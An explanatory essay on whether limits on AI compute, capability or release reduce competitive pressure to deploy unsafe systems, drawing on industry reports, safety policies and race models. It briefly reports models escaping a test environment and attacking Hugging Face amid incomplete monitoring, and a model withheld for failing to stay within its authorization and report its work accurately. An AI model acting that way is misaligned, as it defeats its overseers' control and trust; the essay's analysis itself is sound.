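# Do limits on AI compute, capability or release reduce the pressure to deploy unsafe systems?

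## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems compete for customers and investors, and the first to finish a stronger system can hope to win a large share of the market. Testing a system for dangerous behavior and fixing any problems found can delay when it starts to earn money. A company that fears a rival may therefore deploy a system before knowing whether it is safe.

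Some researchers, lawmakers and company leaders want limits on the computing power that goes into AI, on how capable systems may become, or on when companies may release them. Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One argument for such limits is that they reduce the pressure to deploy unsafe systems. That claim is narrower than the claim that limits make AI safer, because a limit could make disasters rarer by giving safety research more time while leaving every company just as eager to hurry.

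### From chips to customers

Alder is an imagined company with an AI system called Alder One. Alder needs compute, which means the computing work that an AI system requires, or the chips that do it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing AI companies, Gan (2026) also counts data centers and electricity as compute. Alder can use its compute to serve customers, to do research that makes models stronger, or to do research that makes them safer. These uses share the same chips, so an hour of chip time used for one is unavailable for the others. Compute is also expensive. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

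Alder's researchers begin with experiments to find out which designs work, and these use a lot of compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small share of research spending on compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax.

Alder then trains its model. In the simplified account in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a model to predict a very large body of data, and then applies further techniques to draw out the abilities the model has acquired. This gives Alder a long list of numbers, the model's weights, which it can copy as often as it likes. Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

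Alder's own staff use the system before any customer does. They may have it write code or run experiments for its successor, Alder Two. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that systems inside a company often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions on sale. These internal systems may be able to read private code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper also point out that internal use affects everything the public later receives, because it shapes which systems the company builds next and how soon.

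Some reserve the term "internal deployment" for systems available only inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) disputes this definition. Under it, Alder One would no longer count as internally deployed once it went on sale, even though it would still be writing the code for Alder Two. The wider meaning better suits a discussion of limits, so here "internal use" means running a system inside the company that made it, whether or not customers also have it.

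Alder releases its system when it makes the system available to customers or the public. Laws tend to use the word "deploy", and their definitions vary. California's statute on frontier AI, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, but excludes lending it to outside testers. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has nearly the same definition and refers to internal use separately. A 2025 bill from the New York State Senate also counts a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for use that training and evaluation require. Alder could therefore have "deployed" its system under the New York bill months before it did so under the other two texts.

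### What deployment pressure measures

Deployment pressure is the gain a developer expects from releasing or using a system sooner, before anyone has established that it is safe. It is the added value of deploying one month earlier, not the total value of the system.

Suppose Alder expects to earn $10 billion from Alder One if it releases in June and $9.6 billion if it waits until July. The pressure to release in June is the $400 million difference. Suppose also that another month of testing would remove a 2 percent chance of a failure that would cost Alder the whole $10 billion. The testing is then worth about $200 million to Alder, which is less than it would lose by waiting, so it releases in June. If releasing a month earlier had been worth only $100 million, Alder would have waited. Because the pressure depends on the difference between the two dates, a company that expected $100 billion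 whether it released in June or July would have no commercial reason to skip the tests. The $200 million covers only Alder's own loss. This calculation includes harm to everyone else only if something, such as liability law, makes Alder bear some of the loss.

In Gan's model, a company gains from arriving earlier in two ways. The reward is worth slightly more because it comes sooner, and the company is more likely to win the contest prize, the part of the reward that depends on arriving before rivals. Companies in the model choose how fast to do research rather than when to release, but they face the same kind of comparison. With three companies equally far along, and with numbers Gan chose for illustration, arriving a month earlier raises a company's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, before accounting for danger. Getting the reward sooner contributes 0.25 percentage points of that increase.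 The other 2.5 points come from better odds against the two rivals, and would disappear if all three companies arrived a month earlier.

So the pressure does not necessarily rise with the amount of AI. Two companies with modest systems that are competing closely for one large contract have strong reasons to rush, while a company with enormous data centers and no close competitor has much weaker ones. Much of the world's AI compute is used outside the race at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the operating total at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A rule that reduced only the compute used outside that race would reduce the amount of AI but might not change the value of a month to Alder.

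### Three kinds of limit

A limit on compute restricts the chips or computing work that a developer may use. It can cap a single training run or all research, or it can set the share of compute that goes to each use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a forecasting group, suggests that companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research whose results they publish, which would leave 5 percent for making models stronger. Rules of this type do not restrict ideas, and LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that better algorithms can greatly reduce the compute that an advanced model needs. These rules do not restrict release either. Under the 70 percent rule, Alder could not train Alder Two quickly, but it could sell Alder One immediately without testing it.

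A capability limit restricts what a system may be able to do, regardless of how many chips went into it. It may forbid developers to build any system above a measured level, or allow them to build one but not use it for certain work. The AI Futures Project's version restricts which models companies can use for AI research. They could use only models below a set level, or only models that finished training some months earlier (it suggests nine). Alder could still sell its newest model to customers while its own researchers waited to use it. If the limit applied to development instead, Alder could still buy chips and run more copies of the systems it already had.

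A limit on release restricts when, or to whom, a developer may offer a system, but does not by itself restrict training or internal use. It could therefore leave much AI use unrestricted. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected companies to release them. One participant thought companies would sell cheaper models derived from a stronger one that they kept for internal use.

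Some proposals would limit "deployed capability", a phrase that conflates how capable a model is, how many copies of it are running, and how fast they work. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz describes, includes all three, with millions of systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working at machine speed. Each of these factors can change without the others. Alder, for example, could go from running a thousand copies to running a hundred thousand without making any copy smarter. OpenAI found that by June 2026 the top 1 percent of its coding agent's users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which is possible only because many agents run at the same time.

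Increasing a model's ability can also reduce the number of copies that can run. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from GovAI, explains that a model often does better when it spends more compute on each request, but the same chips can then serve fewer copies at once. More copies also can't always make up for a lack of ability. Epoch AI converts computing capacity into an equivalent number of "digital workers", but this figure holds only for tasks that the model can already do. A capability ceiling therefore does not limit the number of copies, and a cap on chips limits copies and speed, but a better design may still raise ability. Ability, number of copies and speed also each need their own unit of measurement.

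### Lower pressure, or less room to act on it

Suppose a road race offers a million dollars to the first car home, and the organizers, worried about crashes, set a speed limit and put cameras along the route. The cars slow down, but every driver still wants the prize as much as before. Drivers will brake later, skip checks at the pit stop, and speed wherever they think there is no camera. If the organizers had instead divided the money equally among all who finished, drivers would have had little reason to speed.

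A limit on AI lowers the pressure to deploy if it makes deploying a month earlier worth less to the developer, and only restrains that pressure if deploying earlier is worth just as much but is forbidden. Both can lead to the same pace. In Gan's model, companies slow to the pace that is best for them as a group if a common rule binds them all to it. They slow to the same pace without a rule if each publishes every research finding immediately, because then no company can get ahead and each bears the full danger that its own research adds. Any single company would still gain by speeding up under the common rule, but not under full and immediate publication.

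The AI Futures Project's plan contains one measure of each sort. The requirement to use 70 percent of compute for customers is a restraint. A company would still profit from more research and might try to get it by paying an outside firm to generate training data, so the plan bans such purchases and relies on auditors and whistleblowers. The requirement to publish safety research changes the incentive. A company that used its safety research compute to make models stronger would be using its own resources for a benefit its competitors would share, so it has little reason to try.

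Restraint can still be useful if it leaves the incentive to rush in place. If it holds, it may prevent as many accidents as changing the reward for rushing would. But it has to keep holding while companies still stand to gain from getting around it, and they can start rushing again as soon as the rule lapses.

A measure can also improve safety without doing either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not address how fast they develop AI. Gan judges that the audits can lower risk by increasing safety effort, but that each company still gains as much from speed.

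### The five premises

The claim that limits reduce deployment pressure rests on five premises, any of which can be false while the others hold. A limit that doesn't reduce the reward for moving fast may still force developers in a race to slow down.

1. Competition creates the pressure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take it as a central assumption that racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage, and employees who signed a 2026 petition for a slower pace blamed "intense competitive pressure", as Axios reported. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability and the benefits of reliable systems can pull the other way. Some of the hurry would also outlast the rivals: a company with no competitors still prefers its revenue sooner.

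2. The limit changes the reward for speed. If a month's head start wins Alder as many customers under the limit as without it, the limit has at most restrained the pressure.

3. The limit does not make the race closer. A rule that holds back the leader while others catch up may bring more companies within reach of the prize. Epoch AI observes that developers behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works and skip much of the costly experimentation, so a cap on research compute could cost a leader more than a follower. What closeness does to safety is a separate matter. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development, it was being behind that pushed them toward the unsafe choice.

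4. The limit binds the rivals that matter. If Alder's strongest competitor is in a country without the rule, Alder loses ground by obeying and has as much to fear as before. The AI Futures Project replies that a domestic limit would slow Chinese developers too, because American companies would have less advanced models for them to copy or steal.

5. Someone can count what the limit restricts, and check it. The FRONTIER Act picks out frontier models by the computing work that went into training them, which has at least a number attached. Internal use is harder. Kwon and Casper stress that it gives off none of the signals, such as user reports and press coverage, by which outsiders learn about a product on the market.

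## Evidence that competition shortens safety work

The evidence that competition makes developers cut safety work comes mostly from employees who talked to reporters and from companies' published safety rules. Most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the newer o3 had days. The newspaper's sources also described less thorough tests and too few resources, and said OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

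Some complaints were about what the tests covered. OpenAI had promised to check whether extra training could make a model useful for, say, making biological weapons, but it had done this only with older, weaker models. Its safety report for o3-mini gave one such result for GPT-4o and none for anything newer, so a company can publish a safety report without the most important result. Testers had also worked on checkpoints, unfinished versions of a model that the company goes on developing, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

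OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could shorten testing without making it worse, so the fall from months to days does not prove that any safety work was lost.

But automation does not address a complaint from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for OpenAI. METR wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting that more effort would have produced higher scores. Testers who underestimate what a model can do will probably also underestimate the harm it can do.

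Another case comes from a September 2026 New York Times report, which МК's *Сотрудники OpenAI предупреждали о рисках ИИ, но их проигнорировали* (2026) summarizes in Russian. Months before new models came out, two OpenAI employees warned managers that testing had too little oversight. Managers wanted faster tests to keep to the company's release dates, and OpenAI did not add more protections. Models later escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. A spokesperson said that OpenAI now takes all reports of vulnerabilities seriously.

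This is stronger evidence of haste than the 2025 report, because the employees described their worries in internal messages at the time. It is weaker evidence about competition. The managers were defending a date, and a company may choose one because of a rival's launch, a promise to customers or a plan to raise money. The account also does not show that slower testing would have kept the models contained.

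OpenAI's testing has not worsened in every respect since 2025. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. However, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published, which makes METR's account weaker evidence.

### Safety rules that mention rivals

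A company's own safety rules are better evidence of motive because they sometimes include its reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this version the policy's most significant update yet. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

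Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

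Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it changed its rules because of competition it expected. The case shows that the prospect of a careless rival can be enough to weaken a promise, but not that Anthropic released any particular model with less care.

The policy still contains a promise to delay, but this one depends on Anthropic's lead. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

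Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that all developers with highly capable models are being careful, it will match its competitors' protections, and delay if it has to. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when competition should do the most damage. Anthropic could still choose to pause in that case, and Anthropic (2026) added a sentence in April clarifying that it is free to do so in any circumstances.

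How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. If so, Anthropic made a promise meant to hold under pressure, then dropped it partly because of that pressure. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company had basically given up on hard commitments, but that doing so openly was more honest than quietly breaking them later.

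Under its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a dangerously capable system in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

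The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause is about risk rather than profit. If one company already sells a model that helps people make weapons, strict safeguards on a second model prevent less harm than they otherwise would. The clause lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards partway toward those of a careless rival, but never lets it loosen them first, so if every developer had the same rule and kept to it, none would start. Because OpenAI must announce the change, outsiders would also know if it used the clause, whereas they might not learn of an unannounced cut in testing.

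OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions, since the internal group that decides whether safeguards are sufficient takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework that provides for this was still in use in autumn 2026. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in May, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it to a new model in September, although the company had announced in August that it would revise the framework.

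Companies also loosen rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the same revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said these harms did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm.

### When being careful pays

Competition can also encourage safety work. Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which it adopts a safety practice and benefits, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing out. Dario Amodei's evidence is mostly about hiring. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that something similar sometimes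 happens with customers and the media, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

This account comes from a chief executive whose company benefits from it. thezvi points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not those practices attracted them. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while it sets its example, which encourages others to race. A rival could copy one of Anthropic's safety practices and still rush the tests before its next launch. Recruits can only reward what they know about, and an extra month of testing is much harder for them to see than a published policy.

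Customers have reasons to want some kinds of safety. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done. Anyone paying for an AI agent would care about both faults. Companies have less commercial reason for caution when the harm would fall on people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a weapon made with a model's help. Even so, Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities.

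Liability law can make a company count harm to strangers too. Alder skipped testing worth $200 million to it because waiting would have cost $400 million. Suppose the testing would also have prevented $300 million of expected harm to other people, and Alder knew that courts would make it pay for that harm. The testing would then be worth $500 million to Alder, and it would wait. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he does not think liability is enough without regulation, and thezvi agrees. A company may not expect to be caught, and it cannot pay damages that exceed everything it owns.

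### Other reasons to hurry

Many employees blame competition for their companies' haste. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, collects comments from people who signed the July 2026 petition for a slower pace. One signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that competitive pressure rewards whoever will move fastest and take the most risk. By the evening of July 28, about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed, including nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's. The signers know the industry from inside, but they are self-selected and may not represent their colleagues. Competition is also a comfortable explanation for a company's haste, because it means no one in particular is at fault.

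Investors may also lead companies to shorten safety work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had spread the work across other teams. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company described this as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team but did not dispute that senior staff in separate areas now did the work. In November more than two dozen sources spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some employees feared that their leaders would put profits ahead of safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back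 even if doing so hurt the company.

Investors do not always punish delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced it had postponed training its next model. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but if shareholders were simply impatient, we would expect the price to have fallen.

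Governments can also press developers to hurry. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* reports that President Trump told AI leaders that American companies could not risk slowing down because "whoever wins AI, wins". This pressure comes from competition between countries, so a rule that bound only American companies would not remove it. The article also cites a count of 16 models that ten Chinese companies launched in September 2026. The count shows how fast they were releasing models but not how long they tested them.

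Overconfidence can cause safety failures even without competition. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that before the Hugging Face attack, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. OpenAI seems to have misjudged where the danger lay, though it may also have been trying to save money or time, since it estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored. МК reports a clearer misjudgment, in which OpenAI rejected a security team's report of a vulnerability, then later apologized and paid the team $6,500.

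These explanations predict different patterns of testing. If investors are the cause, testing should get shorter before a company raises money, even when no rival is about to launch. If overconfidence is the cause, a company should test too little even with a long lead, and test more after a bad surprise. If competition is the cause, testing should shrink when a rival is about to release something and recover when the lead grows. Checking this would require records for many models of when testing began and ended, what it covered and what managers knew about their rivals' plans. The 2025 report compares only GPT-4 with o3, which is far too few models to distinguish the explanations. A message in which a manager moved a launch forward because of a competitor's date would be stronger evidence than another general complaint about racing.

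In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to make its research more secure. Safety work increased while employees were still describing intense competition, so competition cannot be the only thing that determines how much of it a company does. Competition may still have kept OpenAI's precautions too low before the attack. Testing this would require the pressure from rivals to change while a company's view of the danger stayed the same. Anthropic's postponed training run is a small opportunity to study this, because its competitors could use the extra weeks to test for longer, or to release sooner and take its customers.

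## Why competing developers move faster than they would together

Researchers cannot yet separate these causes using company records, but in a formal model they can vary how hard companies compete while holding the danger constant. Economists built such models of competition for patents long before anyone applied them to AI.

### Races for a patent

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modeled identical companies that each decide how much to spend on research. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely, and the company that finishes first takes the whole prize. When more companies take part, each spends less, but the first discovery still comes sooner because more of them are looking for it. Each company also spends more than would be best for the companies as a group.

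Suppose Alder is competing with Birch, an equally advanced rival, for a patent worth $10 billion. By spending another $100 million, Alder can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent. That is worth $200 million to Alder, so it spends the money. But Birch's chance falls by the same two points, which costs Birch $200 million. Together, the two companies gain only because the patent comes a little sooner. If that is worth $20 million, the extra spending leaves them $80 million worse off overall.

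*Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) also found that competition can make research go faster than is best for society. But in these models the main cost of going too fast is wasted money. Models of AI competition add the risk of a disaster that would hurt every company, whichever one caused it.

### When haste is a prisoner's dilemma

The risk of a shared disaster gives each company a reason to slow down, but whether companies do so depends on how likely the disaster is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, models two sides that can each build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If one builds it and keeps control, that side gains and the other loses the same amount. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If the winner loses control of the superintelligence, the result is equally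 bad for both.

Suppose winning is worth 10 to Alder, losing costs it 10, and a disaster costs it 90. With a 5 percent chance of disaster, the payoffs are as follows, with Alder's first in each cell:

| 5 percent chance of disaster | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| Alder races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

Alder and Birch face a prisoner's dilemma. Alder does better by racing whatever Birch does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if Birch pauses, and −4.5 instead of −14 if Birch races. The same is true for Birch, so both race and each gets −4.5, although each would have got 0 if both had paused.

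The game changes if the chance of disaster is 20 percent:

| 20 percent chance of disaster | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| Alder races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Alder now prefers to pause if Birch pauses, and to race only if Birch races. Game theorists call this kind of coordination problem a stag hunt. If both companies agreed to pause, neither would want to break the agreement, but if each expects the other to race, both will race.

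With these payoffs, the game switches at a 10 percent chance of disaster. In general, the threshold is W/(W + D), where W is the benefit of winning and D is the harm from a disaster. It is 1 percent if a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equal. How bad it is to lose the race does not affect the threshold, which depends only on whether a company would race against a rival that had paused.

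A limit is harder to maintain in a prisoner's dilemma, because each company gains by breaking it even when it is certain that the others are obeying. In a coordination problem, companies mainly need a way to check that their rivals are obeying it.

It is unclear whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and that Amodei agreed. This doesn't settle the question, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather all pause than all race. They are in one only if each company would keep racing after its rivals had actually stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, partly because racing makes opponents more likely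 to race.

The answer can also differ between a company and the public. A company that cares only about its profits can lose no more than everything it owns, so D may not be much larger than W. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that someone in charge might gain a much longer life from superintelligence, which would also raise W. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, two governments that count every death could therefore face a coordination problem, while two companies that count only their own losses could face a prisoner's dilemma.

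### The hurdle for one more month

Companies can choose how fast to develop AI as well as whether to race. Gan models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety research, chooses what share to use for making its models stronger, and uses the rest to serve customers.

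The first company to arrive does not always win the contest prize. With Gan's numbers, a company a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied. A catastrophe at any company eliminates the rewards of all three.

Delay can make a catastrophe less likely because safety research continues, and what the companies learn makes every later stage less dangerous. But delay also means spending longer with systems that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the value of a month. If that value is 1 percent, another month makes it about 1 percent more likely that everyone survives, for example raising the chance from 50 to 50.5 percent. A company's hurdle is the lowest value at which it will accept the delay.

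Suppose each company has $10 billion if there is no catastrophe, and the winner gets another $30 billion. Alder has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it expects $20 billion, ignoring the risk of catastrophe. We can work out its hurdle in three steps.

1. Money is worth 0.25 percent less for each month that it is late, so arriving a month earlier gains Alder $50 million.

2. Arriving a month earlier also raises Alder's chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points. With a $30 billion prize, that is worth $500 million. Alder's total gain is $550 million, or 2.75 percent of its expected reward.

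3. If Alder waits alone, the danger falls by only a third as much as it would if all three companies waited, because the other two carry on. Waiting therefore pays for Alder only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

The general formula is:

hurdle = Nr + k(N − 1)p

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, which is how much value money loses for each month it is delayed. Each month's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^k, so a higher k means the prize depends more strongly on arrival dates. The prize makes up a share p of everything the companies stand to gain, here $30 billion out of $60 billion.

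The second part of the formula comes from step 2. When the companies are level, a month's head start raises the chance of winning by k × 1/N × (N − 1)/N. The prize is Np times a company's expected reward, so the gain is k(N − 1)p/N of that reward. The hurdle is N times the sum of this gain and r, because the company counts only one Nth of the danger. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, k = 0.075 and p = 0.5, the first part, Nr, is 0.75 percent and the second, k(N − 1)p, is 7.5 percent, so the hurdle is 8.25 percent.

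If a common rule makes all three companies wait, nobody's chance of winning changes. Each extra month loses them only 0.25 percent, because the money comes later, and they get the full reduction in danger. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if that reduction is worth more than 0.25 percent. If it were worth 3 percent, the group would gain twelve times what it lost by waiting, but no company would wait alone.

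With Gan's numbers, the racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the rule that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent.

### The prize and the uncounted danger

Racing companies hurry because a head start helps them win and because each ignores most of the danger it adds. Gan removes each cause separately to see how much it matters. The table's 4.5 percent hurdle and 37 months come from putting Gan's numbers into Gan's formulas.

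| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| They race, with k halved | 4.5 | 8 | 29 | 49 |
| They race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| The prize no longer depends on arrival dates | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
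| A common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule that is due to the contest depends on which change comes first. If the contest ends first, so that the prize no longer depends on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes about 91 percent of the gap. If each company first starts to count all the danger that its own research adds, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and ending the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

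The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every gain from speed, including a better chance of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger. Removing either force therefore also weakens the other.

### A speed that Gan assumed

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, and chose k so that the model would produce that share. The racing speed is therefore an assumption rather than a finding, and the result depends on it. If companies do race this fast when another month of delay would be worth 8.3 percent, impatience and uncounted danger cannot explain it, because together they produce a hurdle of only 0.75 percent.

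Gan attributes the rest to the contest. But a k chosen this way would also include the effect of any other reason to hurry. Overconfident managers might move just as fast because they thought another month would barely reduce the danger, and the model would overestimate how much they cared about beating their rivals. The model doesn't show which of the causes in the previous section matters most.

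The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent and refits the model, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first, and for 44 percent on average. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, impatience and uncounted danger push companies past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though an estimate that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general one.

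The 69 months are also not a forecast of what companies would agree to, because the model leaves out what they earn from customers along the way, and they lose only a little by waiting for their final reward. If a common rule could add at most 12 months, the best version would take 30 months and leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. Delay also helps only if the companies learn something useful about safety. If they don't, slowing down in Gan's model just prolongs the exposure to danger, and companies wouldn't do it whether they were racing or under a common rule.

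### More companies and more resources

The hurdle rises with the number of companies, from 5.0 percent for two to 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. Two companies use 11 percent of their compute for capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four use 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent chance.

Under Gan's formula, adding a third or fourth company hardly changes the pressure on Alder. The gain from arriving a month earlier is 2.5 percent with two companies, 2.75 percent with three and about 2.7 percent with four. With more rivals, a month's head start raises Alder's chance of winning by less, but the percentage stays similar because Alder also expects a smaller reward to begin with.

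The hurdle rises mainly because Gan divides the same total danger among more companies, so each company takes a smaller part of it into account. If each new company brings its own danger instead, the hurdle is highest with three companies. The total danger still rises with the number of companies in the cases Gan tested, from one company to five, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. The paper finds that when more companies share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if someone builds it.

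Once enough companies are competing, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose a company that builds AGI safely gains $100 billion, a disaster costs every company $50 billion, and rushing has raised the chance of disaster to 70 percent. Building AGI then has an expected value of $30 billion minus $35 billion, a loss of $5 billion, so each company would rather nobody built it. But if two rivals will build it anyway, a third company faces the same $35 billion expected loss whether or not it joins them, and joining gives it a chance of winning. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda says that such companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

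*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect", because a loss that Alder will suffer either way cancels out when Alder compares its options. In Gan's model the loss does not cancel completely, because Alder can reduce the danger a little by slowing down. The cancellation is most plausible when a company thinks its rivals will cause the same disaster at about the same time.

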